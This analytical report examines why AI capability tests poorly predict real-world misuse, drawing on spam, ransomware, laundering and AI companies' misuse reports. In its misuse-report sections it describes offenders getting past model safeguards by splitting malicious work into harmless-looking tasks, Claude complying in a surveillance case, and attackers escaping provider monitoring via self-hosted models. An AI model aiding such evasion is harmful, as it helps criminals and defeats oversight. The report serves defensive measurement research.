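For *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues infiltrated a spamming operation to measure what spam earns. The spammers controlled Storm, a network of infected computers. The researchers ran eight machines that relayed the spammers' orders to the rest of the network, and they changed the links in those orders so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the spammers' online pharmacy. They counted a "sale" when a visitor reached the purchase page, and took no money.

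| Stage, over 26 days | Number |
|---|---|
| Pharmacy emails addressed | 347,590,389 |
| Accepted by mail servers (estimate) | 82,700,000 |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 |
| Visits to the purchase page | 28 |

The 28 orders would have brought in $2,731.88. Sending the spam would have cost more than $25,000 at the going rate of just under $80 per million emails. Kanich and colleagues suspect the spammers owned the network, since hiring it would have lost them money.

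Storm also sent emails that tried to get people to install a program, which the researchers replaced with a harmless one. In one of these campaigns, about one recipient in 265,000 ran the program, while only one in 12.4 million recipients of the pharmacy emails reached the purchase page. An email from Storm would therefore have been about 47 times as likely to infect a computer as to bring in a customer.

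But the operators were short of customers, and AI might help by writing more persuasive emails. Kanich and colleagues also warn strongly against applying their rates to other campaigns.

### Three banks behind the spam trade

The customers' payments went through very few banks. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion links from three months of spam and placed more than 100 orders for medicines, fake luxury goods and software. They obtained transaction details for 76 purchases, which went through 13 banks. After weighting by spam volume, they estimated that three banks handled payments for over 95% of the advertised goods. Because they hadn't bought from every site, they assumed that sites of the same brand used the same bank, which their purchases mostly confirmed.

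Banks were also the hardest part of the business to replace. A spammer who lost a web address could buy another for under a dollar, but a new account for taking card payments took days or weeks to set up.

This is good evidence that closing a few accounts would have hurt the spammers, but weaker evidence that payment processing limited their sales. Nothing suggests that the three banks were short of capacity, so they could presumably have charged twice as many cards if better emails had doubled the number of customers.

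### Stolen passwords and money mules

Password theft comes closer to a true capacity limit. *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) begins with a US rule that generally limits a customer's loss from a fraudulent electronic transfer to $50. If a password were enough to send money irreversibly and without a trace, dishonest customers could send money to themselves, report a theft and collect a refund. Banks therefore have to be able to reverse transfers that need only a password.

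To get around this, the thief recruits a money mule, someone who receives the stolen money in their own account and forwards it by a method that nobody can reverse. Many mules think they have a real job. Suppose the thief moves $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and wires the remaining $8,100 to the thief. When the bank discovers the fraud, it refunds the victim and takes the $9,000 back from the mule, who ends up $8,100 poorer.

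Florêncio and Herley cite the journalist Brian Krebs, who found that most mules handle a single transfer. At that rate, one network of infected computers that collected 8,310 banking passwords in ten days would have needed about 300,000 mules a year to use every password. The networking company Cisco claimed in 2010 that stolen logins might outnumber the available mules by as much as 10,000 to 1. At anything like that ratio, doubling the number of stolen passwords would not increase the money stolen.

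This argument rests on banking rules, and nobody measured the shortage of mules directly. Florêncio and Herley also point out that criminals offered stolen logins for sale at no more than about 5% of the account balance, which suggests that emptying the account was the valuable part of the work. But they warn that many of these offers may be fake, which would also explain the low prices. Their conclusions cover only US consumers' bank accounts.

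Criminals can avoid the problem by getting victims to send the money themselves in a form that is hard to reverse. Scammers do this, and so do ransomware gangs, which lock or steal a victim's files and demand payment to restore them or keep them secret. Bitcoin accounted for 97% of the ransomware transactions in *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025), a report by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit. A gang paid in Bitcoin can collect the ransom without a mule, but the victim still has to agree to pay.

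### Ransomware: more victims, no more money

Cryptocurrency transfers are public, so analysts can add up the ransoms they recognise. The analysis firm Chainalysis (2026), in *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*, traced $820 million in payments in 2025, 8% less than in 2024. Over the same period, the number of victims that gangs claimed rose by 50% to a record.

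The 8% fall in revenue is probably not real, because Chainalysis raises its estimates as it finds older payments. Its estimate for 2024 grew from $813 million to $892 million within a year, and it expects the 2025 figure to approach or exceed $900 million. The first estimate for 2025 was about 1% higher than the first estimate for 2024, so revenue was roughly flat.

The 50% rise in victims is also uncertain, because it comes from the websites where gangs name organisations and threaten to publish their data. Suppose gangs attack 1,000 organisations a year and name only those that refuse to pay. If the share that pays falls from 50% to 25%, the number named rises from 500 to 750, a 50% increase with no extra attacks. Real gangs are less consistent, and some repost old victims or copy names from rivals. But part of the apparent growth in attacks may come from more victims refusing to pay.

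The available figures for 2026 look similar. *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (Davison, 2026) reports that the security firm Check Point found record victim numbers in the third quarter. Coveware, which helps victims respond to extortion, reports in *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) that the share of its clients who paid fell to a record low in the second quarter. The median payment halved to $150,000, but a few very large payments, many of them from law firms, helped nearly triple the average to $1.88 million.

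### How many victims pay?

Estimates of the share of ransomware victims who paid in 2025 and 2026 range from about a fifth to more than half. News reports on Chainalysis's work, including Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*, give its annual rates for earlier years. Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows* gives Coveware's figure for late 2025. Trent (2026), in *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop*, cites figures from Verizon and the security firm GuidePoint. The two highest recent estimates come from surveys by Sophos (2026) and Proofpoint. SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026) summarises the Proofpoint survey.

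| Source | Victims counted | Period | Share who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis | Estimate for all victims | 2022 | 79% |
| Chainalysis | Estimate for all victims | 2023 | 72% |
| Chainalysis | Estimate for all victims | 2025 | 28% |
| Coveware | Its own cases | Third quarter of 2025 | 23% |
| GuidePoint | Cases it negotiated | Third quarter of 2026 | Under 21% |
| Verizon | Ransomware breaches it examined | 2026 report | 31% |
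| Sophos | Survey of victims with encrypted files | 2026 report | 48% |
| Proofpoint | Survey of victims | 2026 report | 54% |

Some of these figures are more compatible than they look. Sophos found that 56% of attacks encrypted data and that 48% of victims whose data was encrypted paid. If no other victims had paid, the payment rate across all attacks would be 0.56 × 0.48, or about 27%, close to Chainalysis's 28%. Proofpoint's 54% is harder to reconcile with the rest.

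The sources also disagree about the trend. Chainalysis's payment rate fell from about 63% in 2024 to 28% in 2025, a suspiciously large drop for one year. Sophos says the share of victims who pay after their data is encrypted has stayed near half for four years.

### Why fewer victims pay

Victims refuse to pay most often when data theft is the only threat. Better backups are a common explanation for refusals, because a company that can restore its files doesn't need to buy them back, but backups don't stop a gang from publishing stolen data. Coveware estimates in *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) that about a quarter of victims paid in one data-theft-only campaign in 2021. Among its own cases of this type, the share that paid was 19% in the third quarter of 2025 and 15% in the second quarter of 2026.

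Distrust explains this decline better. In February 2024 police took over the LockBit gang's systems and found data the gang had promised to delete. In June 2026 a gang stole customer records from the software company Klue. Klue reportedly paid to have them deleted, but a second criminal group turned out to have samples. Nobody can check whether a gang has kept its promise after a victim pays for silence, and Coveware thinks companies have learned this from experience.

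Police action probably explains much of the fall in ransomware payments in 2024. US banks and other financial firms reported 1,512 ransomware incidents to FinCEN in 2023 and 1,476 in 2024, but payments fell by a third, from $1.1 billion to $734 million. Around the start of 2024, police disrupted two of the largest gangs, ALPHV and LockBit. ALPHV had averaged about $1.1 million per reported incident and LockBit about $715,000, compared with about $320,000 for Akira, which kept operating. Removing the two highest earners would reduce total payments much more than the number of incidents, as happened in 2024. FinCEN's figures are only a rough guide because they include attempted payments and cover only what firms noticed and reported.

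Disrupting large gangs has not stopped smaller ones from forming. By 2025 some analysts were tracking as many as 85 active groups, and by late 2026 the ten largest accounted for less than half of claimed victims. Governments have also sanctioned companies that host gangs' servers. Chainalysis thinks this raised the gangs' costs but concedes it did not drastically reduce attacks.

### Access is cheap

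The falling price of access to hacked networks suggests that breaking in is not what limits ransomware, and it is better evidence of this than the payment totals. Some hackers, called initial access brokers, specialise in breaking into networks and sell the access to gangs. The average price fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, according to figures that the security firm Darkweb IQ gave Chainalysis. Darkweb IQ describes an oversupply of access, which it attributes partly to AI-assisted tools.

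In 2025, Chainalysis could trace about $14 million in payments to brokers who sell access to hacked networks, compared with $820 million in ransoms. If every gang had bought its access from brokers, access would have cost less than 2% of ransom revenue. The true cost is higher because many gangs break in themselves, but it is still a small fraction of the ransom.

Full control of a large company's network still sells at a premium, so some technical skill remains scarce. The agents in the PaperCut campaign gained that level of control over only 3% of their victims. If better agents could routinely gain full control, they would increase the supply of expensive access as well as cheap access.

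Gangs can also earn a great deal with little technical skill. Silent Ransom, the group that received the large payments from law firms, phones staff while posing as technical support and has sent people into offices. In *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026), Coveware predicts that the campaign will affect most of the 100 largest US law firms. The group succeeds because it chooses victims who have the most to lose from exposure.

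### Spending the money

Anyone can follow a ransom payment from one cryptocurrency address to the next, so the gang has to break the trail before it spends the money. Launderers do this for a commission by moving the money through many addresses and accounts, then paying it out in another form. They need people who control accounts that don't attract suspicion. They also need a reputation for honesty, because criminals can't sue a launderer who steals their money.

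The supply of laundering services is very large, so laundering is probably not much of a bottleneck. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports Chainalysis's estimate that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, about 100 times the year's known ransoms. Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion of it. They had grown from a handful of active addresses a few years earlier to nearly 1,800.

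The amount of money criminals can launder does not have a low fixed ceiling. Garcia (2025) reports in *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again* that North Korea stole about $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, more than twice what all ransomware gangs are known to have received. It still found enough launderers, though it had a state's resources, which most gangs lack.

Some of the growth may come from better detection. In *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025), Chainalysis raised its estimate of illicit transactions in 2023, largely because it had identified more criminal organisations, including launderers who sold services through the Huione platform. Yearly totals also can't show what closing a laundering market achieves, because the total stays the same if customers move to a competitor, and growth elsewhere can hide the loss if they give up. The Record's *Ransomware payments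 dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* describes sanctions and indictments against laundering services that gangs used. The $82 billion total suggests launderers still had plenty of capacity, although the total might have been larger without those measures.

### Could AI make it easier to get paid?

So far, criminals seem to use AI mostly in the early stages of ransomware attacks, where Proofpoint found that it improved phishing emails and research on targets. Those stages were already cheap, so a gang would gain much more by getting a higher share of victims to pay. If AI helped it persuade 20% of data-theft victims to pay instead of 15%, its income from them would rise by a third, assuming the same average payment.

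Chainalysis says researchers saw some gangs experimenting with AI negotiation tools in mid-2025, but it gives no results. Automated negotiation could help a group like Cl0p, which took data from more victims than it could manage. It can't resolve victims' distrust, because a chatbot is no better than a person at proving that a gang has deleted its copies of the data.

Gangs might gain more by using AI to search the data they steal. The incident response firm Arete told Chainalysis that some groups now analyse stolen data to make more specific threats. Language models can process thousands of documents quickly, so they could let gangs do this to many more victims, though Arete doesn't say that these groups use AI.

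One way AI could ease the shortage of mules for password thieves is by forging identity documents. When Florêncio and Herley wrote, opening a US bank account required identification and a visit to a branch, usually one with cameras. A bank that opens accounts online has to rely on images and video, which AI can fake. If each false account cleared five transfers before the bank froze it, a thief would need only one account for every five stolen passwords. The payment totals don't record how criminals opened their accounts, so they can't show how often criminals used AI to do it.

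AI could also help criminals recruit real mules. Recruiting one is itself a scam, in which the criminal has to win someone's trust with a fake job. If AI reduces the work those conversations take, as it seems to be doing for other scams, mules may become much less scarce. This would be easy to miss in a test of hacking ability, even though a larger supply of mules could let thieves use passwords they already have.

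### Crimes that don't need a payment

A shortage of paying victims doesn't limit spies who want a company's secrets or saboteurs who want to shut it down, because they don't need to make money from their attacks. They may still run short of skilled staff or worthwhile targets, but a large gain in a test of hacking ability is more likely to mean a large gain in practice for them than for criminals who need to be paid.

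Harassers also don't need to get paid, and they often need very little skill. Hughes and colleagues report that in early 2026, people used the image generator of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to make sexualised and violent images of real people without their consent. The users didn't need to specially adapt the tool, sell the images or recruit an accomplice.

Even when criminals want money, their income is a poor guide to the harm they cause. Chainalysis puts the economic damage from the 2025 cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover at about $2.5 billion, roughly three times the total ransoms it traced that year. A company that refuses to pay may still lose weeks of production, so AI that helped gangs attack more companies could do a lot of damage without increasing their revenue.

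## AI companies' misuse reports: what they can and cannot count

Payment totals and crime statistics rarely show whether a criminal used AI. The companies that run commercial models are better placed to know because offenders' requests pass through their systems, and their logs are the most detailed evidence of how offenders use AI. Several of these companies publish reports on the misuse they find, but the reports describe selected cases, so they can't show how common misuse is.

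### Anthropic's September 2026 report

The report in which Anthropic described the five biological cases covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It sorts them into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations (covert attempts to sway public opinion), surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and illicit distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers without permission. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases it had found and warns that they "aren't typical misuse". They include:

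- A French-speaking hacktivist, working alone, attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. The hacktivist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets.
- A Chinese app studio filled more than 20 dating apps with AI personas while advertising the service as fully human. In two weeks, over 4,700 personas talked to at least 25,000 people.
- A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages.
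- A consultant built a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service that monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards.

The offenders used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one case of distillation, investigators found no misuse of the more capable Fable and Mythos models. Stronger safeguards and restricted access to Mythos may explain this, or investigators may have missed some misuse.

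Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, and judges it by speed, scale and depth. Depth seems to mean how far an attacker gets into each target. The best examples of speed and scale come from suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group already known for large data thefts. In one breach, the attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers.

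These figures describe what the attackers did with AI, but what they would have done without it is a matter of judgement. If they would have robbed 150 of the 200 customers anyway, the uplift ratio was about 1.3, and if they would have managed only 20, it was 10. Unlike a controlled trial, an investigation of a real crime has no comparison group for measuring what would have happened without AI.

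### Why the cases don't add up to a rate

A misuse rate also requires deciding what to count. The number of accounts is a poor guide to the number of offenders, as four of Anthropic's cases show:

| Operation | Claude accounts | Who used them |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation for Alibaba's models | More than 3,500 at the peak | One company |
| Iranian surveillance tools | 16 | Two linked units |
| A reseller passing on requests | 1 | More than a dozen unrelated customers |
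| Attacks on European political groups | Stolen access keys | One person |

Counting messages would be no better. Alibaba's distillation campaign involved over 151 million exchanges in about three months, while the dating apps produced 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The campaign was far larger by that measure, but the apps deceived thousands of people directly.

Attempts are also hard to count. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian actor, but its safeguards worked less consistently when the actor split the work into smaller, harmless-looking tasks. Ten refusals could therefore come from ten offenders who gave up or from one who kept rephrasing.

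Nobody knows how many operations Anthropic missed. The hacktivist used stolen keys, so the attacks looked like the key owners' activity. The instructions behind the dating personas looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. Some customers use services that don't retain their conversations, which leaves Anthropic less to investigate. Anthropic started investigating a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic only after an outside group tipped it off.

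The hacktivist got into 14 of 42 organisations, but this one-in-three rate is not a reliable estimate of how often such attacks succeed, because Anthropic was choosing notable cases. Someone who attacked 42 organisations and got into none of them would have been less likely to appear in the report.

Even when Anthropic finds an operation, it often can't see the outcome. It says it loses sight of an influence operation once the operation goes live, and then has to rely on public sources and other companies' data. In a weapons case in Yemen, engineers came back within hours of a rocket test to ask Claude why the test had failed, and Anthropic inferred the failure from that.

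### A rising share of serious cases

Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the threat the actor posed, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the period to 56.1% in the second.

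Guru and colleagues conclude that more people are using AI for cyber operations and that what they do is becoming riskier. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise, though they also saw more actors asking for help once inside a network.

The share of banned accounts with at least a medium score can rise even if their number doesn't. Suppose Anthropic bans 400 accounts in the first half of the year, of which 134 (33.5%) have at least a medium score. In the second half, better filters drive away many of the crudest users, so the number of low-scoring accounts falls from 266 to 105. If Anthropic again bans 134 riskier accounts, they now make up 56% of the total.

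The 832 accounts were also limited to those with enough detail for the researchers to classify their techniques. People who asked a few questions and left are probably underrepresented, which may partly explain why the median account used Claude for 16 attack techniques.

A high score doesn't mean anyone was harmed. Guru and colleagues add the components of the score instead of multiplying them, so someone who builds working malware still gets a score even if there is no known victim. That makes sense for deciding whom to investigate, but it means the scores can't be used to estimate damage.

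### How OpenAI's and Google's reports compare

OpenAI also publishes case studies, which show why a single company's records are incomplete. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that offenders seldom stay on one platform and may use different AI models at different stages of their work. An earlier edition (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently meant for other models. Each provider would see only part of such an operation, and adding up the providers' totals could count it twice.

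Several of OpenAI's cases also show that an operation can use AI without achieving much or relying heavily on AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an elaborate campaign around a supposed expert community in Israel, but the campaign seems to have reached relatively small audiences. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described fake journalists and a fake research centre. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of what the centre published appeared to be original research by local employees, who seem not to have known they were working for Russians.

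Anthropic likewise found that most of the influence content it identified attracted little or no genuine engagement. The operations that reached the most people did so through state radio and television. A count of AI-assisted influence operations would therefore be a poor measure of how many people they influenced.

Google Threat Intelligence Group based its May 2026 report on misuse of Gemini, its own research, and investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. The November edition, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), also covers other companies' AI tools. Google can sometimes compare what an offender asked a model to do with what investigators found on a victim's network, which a company with only chat logs can't do.

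That still doesn't show what would have happened without Google's intervention. Google may have stopped a large attack by finding the zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to develop, or the attack might have failed anyway. In either case, there would be no victims to count.

### Other places to look for AI in attacks

The essay *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* identifies six sources of information about attackers' use of AI. The table summarises its assessment of them.

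| Source | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluations | What models can do under set conditions | Live defenders and the tools real attackers use |
| Defenders' use of AI to find flaws and test networks | Whether AI works on real systems | Differences between defensive and criminal work |
| Publicly available hacking tools | The least that attackers have access to | Private and specialised tools |
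| Criminal forums and markets | What offenders want, buy and discuss | Sophisticated groups and private chats |
| Investigations after attacks | What happened to a victim, and sometimes how | AI use that left no trace, and attacks that victims keep private |
| AI providers' logs | Exactly what an offender asked a model to do | Models that offenders run themselves |

The first three mostly show what attackers could do, while the other three come closer to showing what attackers actually do. Those other three cover different offenders, so their findings can differ and still all be correct. For example, forum members may be unimpressed by AI while a provider is watching a state-backed group use it every day.

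Investigators sometimes find strong evidence of AI use. The firm Gambit Security got into one attacker's private servers and found the instructions and permissions the attacker had given to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The LAMEHUG malware contacts a language model during an attack to generate new code, so anyone who examines the program can see that it uses AI.

More often, investigators have only indirect signs of AI use, such as commands arriving faster than a person could type them. An ordinary script can also work that fast, and an attacker can slow an agent down to look human. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* warns that attackers may also use AI to hide their activity better. Many victims never investigate deeply enough to find out whether AI was involved.

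### Models that leave no logs with their developers

When someone uses Claude or ChatGPT, each request goes to a computer that the developer or one of its partners controls. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine sends nothing to the model's developer, which therefore has no requests to examine and no account to ban.

Anthropic's cases include people who had already moved some of their work to models the company can't monitor. The Malian surveillance platform runs on local models, so banning the consultant who built it with Claude didn't stop it from operating. A Chinese military researcher ran a self-hosted model alongside Claude while developing targeting software.

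*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* predicts that attackers will leave commercial services if open-weight models become similarly cost-effective, if safeguards become too restrictive, or if most attacks don't need the best models. The agents in the autumn's attacks mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, which suggests that many attackers can already do without the best models.

Such a move could make misuse appear to fall while it was rising. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 offenders use a commercial service, and its operator catches and reports 40% of them, or 200. A year later there are 1,500 offenders, but only 300 still use the service. If the operator still catches 40%, its reported cases fall from 200 to 120, even though the number of offenders has grown by half.

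The model recorded in a log may also differ from the one the user meant to use. Anthropic found that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, had secretly passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days. Anyone who misused what they thought was Kimi could have shown up in Anthropic's records. A criminal reseller also sold access to a different model under the name "Claude", so its customers' misuse would not have shown up in those records.

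### What victims report

Evidence from victims doesn't depend on which model the offender used, but most victims don't go to the police. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* cites a US Justice Department finding that victims report only 15% of cybercrime to law enforcement. The essay doesn't give a year for this figure or define cybercrime, so the figure is best treated as rough. At a 15% reporting rate, each reported crime represents about 6.7 actual ones, compared with ten at 10% and four at 25%.

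A single average also hides large differences between crimes. A company cannot easily conceal an attack that stops its factories, but victims seldom report the small scams that AI makes more profitable.

Surveys can reach people who never contacted the police, but Florêncio and Herley have shown that a few extreme answers can dominate survey estimates of cybercrime losses.

Suppose researchers survey 1,000 people to estimate losses among 200 million adults, so each respondent represents 200,000 people. Twenty respondents say they lost 500 dollars each, which scales up to 2 billion dollars nationally. One more says they lost 50,000 dollars, which adds 10 billion and brings the estimate to 12 billion. If that respondent typed an extra zero and really lost 5,000 dollars, the estimate should have been 3 billion.

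Exaggerated losses in a survey don't cancel out, because nobody can report a loss below zero to balance them. But a survey's estimate can also be too low if the sample happens to miss the few people with enormous losses.

The problem is worse for estimates of AI's share. If the person who reported losing 50,000 dollars is the only one who blames AI, AI's estimated share of all losses will be 83%, but without that one answer it would be zero. The FBI's complaint totals avoid this problem because the bureau adds up complaints without scaling them to the whole population, so one false claim of 50,000 dollars adds only 50,000 dollars to the total.

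### Incentives and new labels

The companies that publish misuse reports can profit from alarming ones. In *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (November 2026), Google warned that attacks were becoming autonomous and promoted its own AI defence product. When Anthropic reports dangerous uses of Claude, it also advertises Claude's capabilities. The National (2026) quoted a social media user who complained that Anthropic's claims "cannot be verified".

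This complaint is partly fair, since outsiders can't inspect the logs. But some details have outside support. One Russian group in Anthropic's report attacked hotel guests through the hotels' Wi-Fi, using a method Microsoft had already described. Anthropic also admits to embarrassing failures, which a company interested only in publicity would probably have left out. In one Chinese surveillance case, Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened.

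Developers may also be reluctant to publicise misuse they failed to stop, just as companies may be reluctant to disclose a security breach. Commercial interests can therefore make misuse look more or less common than it is.

Adding a category of misuse can make reported cases rise even if misuse itself does not. Anthropic began reporting conventional weapons work as a separate kind of misuse after its November 2025 report, and has since introduced filters designed to detect more of it. Reported cases would rise from zero whether or not more people were using Claude to design weapons. The FBI's new label for AI-related complaints has the same problem. When the bureau publishes its second year of figures, part of any increase may come from people getting used to the label.

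### What it would take to measure a rate

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* proposes that governments set up an exchange where AI providers, cloud companies and others pool what they know about attacks by AI agents. To produce a rate, the exchange would also need denominators, such as the number of incidents that investigators examined for signs of AI and the number in which they found none. Without these counts, it would only provide a larger collection of selected cases.

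Matching cases from different sources would let researchers estimate how many AI-run attacks nobody had identified as such. Suppose AI providers find 200 AI-run attacks in their logs, and incident responders independently find 100 by investigating victims' networks. If 20 attacks appear on both lists, the responders found 10% of the attacks the providers knew about. If they also found 10% of the attacks the providers missed, the true total is about 1,000. The two lists together contain 280 attacks, so about 720 are on neither.

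Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. It works here even if many attackers run their own models, as long as responders are as likely to catch those attackers as they are to catch others. If attackers who run their own models are better at hiding, the true total is higher than the estimate.

The method also requires a shared definition of an AI-run attack. A common forensic standard could separate cases where investigators recovered the attacker's prompts from cases where they inferred AI use from speed alone. Published totals could then list the two separately, so that readers would not mistake a change in investigators' willingness to infer AI use for a change in the number of AI-run attacks.

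Decoy systems, like those that VulnCheck and GreyNoise run, record attacks without relying on victims to notice and report them. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* suggests designing some decoys to draw out information about AI agents. If researchers kept 1,000 identical decoys online and agents attacked 50 of them in one month and 200 in another, that would be good evidence that agents were attacking that kind of system more often. The decoys would reveal much less about attackers who choose their victims carefully, and nothing about scams unless researchers also created fake victims.

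Even a complete count of AI-run attacks wouldn't show how many the same people would have carried out without AI. Account bans might provide some evidence, because researchers could check whether offenders attack less often after losing access. But this works only if the offenders stay without AI for a while, and one operator Anthropic banned in May 2026 was back within days.

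## How to read an evaluation when the question is how much misuse to expect

How much more crime to expect when a model passes an alarming test depends partly on which of the four explanations applies to that kind of crime. In the table, "supported" means some direct evidence favours an explanation, "weak" means the evidence is thin or counts against it, and "untested" means the evidence doesn't bear on it.

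| Case | Other bottlenecks | Diffusion lag | Substitution | Reporting artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices in the laboratory | Supported | Untested | Weak | Weak |
| Biological attacks | Supported | Weak | Untested | Weak |
| AI coding help on criminal forums | Supported | Weak | Supported | Untested |
| Software flaws found by AI | Supported | Weak | Untested | Supported |
| Attacks run by AI agents | Untested | Supported | Weak | Supported |
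| Scams | Supported | Weak | Supported | Supported |
| Ransoms and cash-out | Supported | Untested | Untested | Supported |
| AI companies' misuse reports | Untested | Untested | Untested | Supported |

These marks are judgements, and "supported" doesn't mean anyone has measured how much of a gap the explanation accounts for. Bottlenecks have support in six cases, but the bottleneck differs each time. It might be a workable cloning plan, a scammer's time or a victim willing to pay. Diffusion lag has support only for attacks run by agents. On the forums and in the scam compounds, offenders had already adopted AI widely, so slow adoption can't explain much there.

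How well a test result predicts misuse also depends on the kind of misuse. People who commit crimes for profit are numerous and respond to costs, so a forecaster can estimate what a saving would be worth to them. That estimate is little help in predicting what someone who wants to start an epidemic will do. The amount of physical work involved also matters, because Chan and colleagues conclude that AI's uplift in biology is mostly in digital tasks. They also warn against directly comparing estimates from written tests, computer analyses and laboratory trials. Finally, a forecaster can check a prediction about frequent crimes within months, while a prediction about biological attacks could take decades to check.

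### Finding the expensive steps

One way to use a test to estimate how much misuse to expect is to ask which parts of a crime take a lot of resources and whether AI could reduce the amount needed. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this for cyberattacks in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025). They started with more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from over 20 countries. They used these attempts and records of past breaches to choose seven common attack patterns, including phishing, malware and attacks on previously unknown flaws.

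To find the steps that take the most resources, ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated what a typical Google specialist working without AI would need to repeat 13 famous attacks, such as the WannaCry worm and the SolarWinds espionage campaign. On average, they estimated that preparing the attack tools would take 36% of the resources, researching the target 19%, and installing the tools on the victim's system only 3%.

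By Amdahl's law, a model that made tool preparation free would let an attacker launch about 1.6 times as many attacks on the same budget, while one that made installation free would allow only 1.03 times as many. Each step's share of an attack's cost therefore helps evaluators choose which skills to test. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 unpublished challenges the Google DeepMind team gave it. That score is now far out of date, but the cost shares should go out of date more slowly.

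These costs are for a well-paid specialist repeating unusually large attacks, so they may not apply to a gang that rents its tools. They also leave out laundering, which comes after the attack. Attackers may keep any money they save instead of spending it on more attacks.

### Adding adoption and impact

In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue that evaluators should also ask how often offenders would use a capability and how much harm that would cause. Offenders are more likely to adopt a tool that cuts costs, reaches many targets at once, requires little skill or helps them evade defences. The harm is greater if the tool appeals to capable groups, makes a new kind of attack possible or brings in new attackers.

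Lukošiūtė and Swanda tried this approach on chatbots used as hacking assistants, writing 100 technical questions that an attacker might ask and phrasing them without obvious malice. Three leading models of the time answered at least 90% of them, and got between a third and just over half right. The same models complied with only 8% to 34% of the openly malicious requests in an existing benchmark. Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as moderate, lower than the high compliance rate alone might suggest, because the answers mainly helped people with some skill to use known techniques faster.

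Phishing provides evidence that capability alone doesn't determine misuse. ChatGPT made fluent emails easy to write in late 2022, but the FBI saw no notable increase in phishing reports in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group recorded a gradual rise in phishing until March 2023, then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom's programme of free web addresses. If that is right, a supply of free addresses mattered more to phishers than help with writing did.

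Nobody can score a rating of "moderate" against later events, which is a weakness of the method. But Lukošiūtė and Swanda said what would raise their estimate, including openly available tools that automate later stages of an attack. Similar tools arrived in 2026 with the agent frameworks, and attacks rose that autumn.

### Asking experts for numbers

Researchers use risk models to try to quantify the factors that tests leave out. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) ran a pilot with Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. They told cybersecurity experts the hardest challenge that a model could solve, then asked how likely a criminal group with that model would be to create working malware.

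The starting figure without AI was 25%. The experts estimated 30% to 35% with the models of the time, and 40% to 65% with a model that had mastered Cybench. The uplift ratios are therefore 1.2 to 1.4 and 1.6 to 2.6, respectively. Only seven experts answered every question, they had 15 minutes for each challenge, and their answers varied widely.

The later cyber models by Murray and colleagues covered whole attacks. Nine experts estimated the factors in one of these models, which covered ransomware attacks on smaller companies. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about chances of success. Part of the reason may be that these quantities, unlike probabilities, have no fixed upper limit.

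Murray and colleagues used language models to simulate the experts for the other eight scenarios. On the one scenario that both humans and models estimated, the models' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but some of their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) tests similar panels against human experts and verifiable benchmark results, and reports encouraging findings. Nobody can yet verify the number of attackers this way, so models and human experts could agree on it and both be wrong.

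Murray and colleagues left out safeguards and did not model how defenders might respond. They say their results are illustrative and warn against reading them as forecasts.

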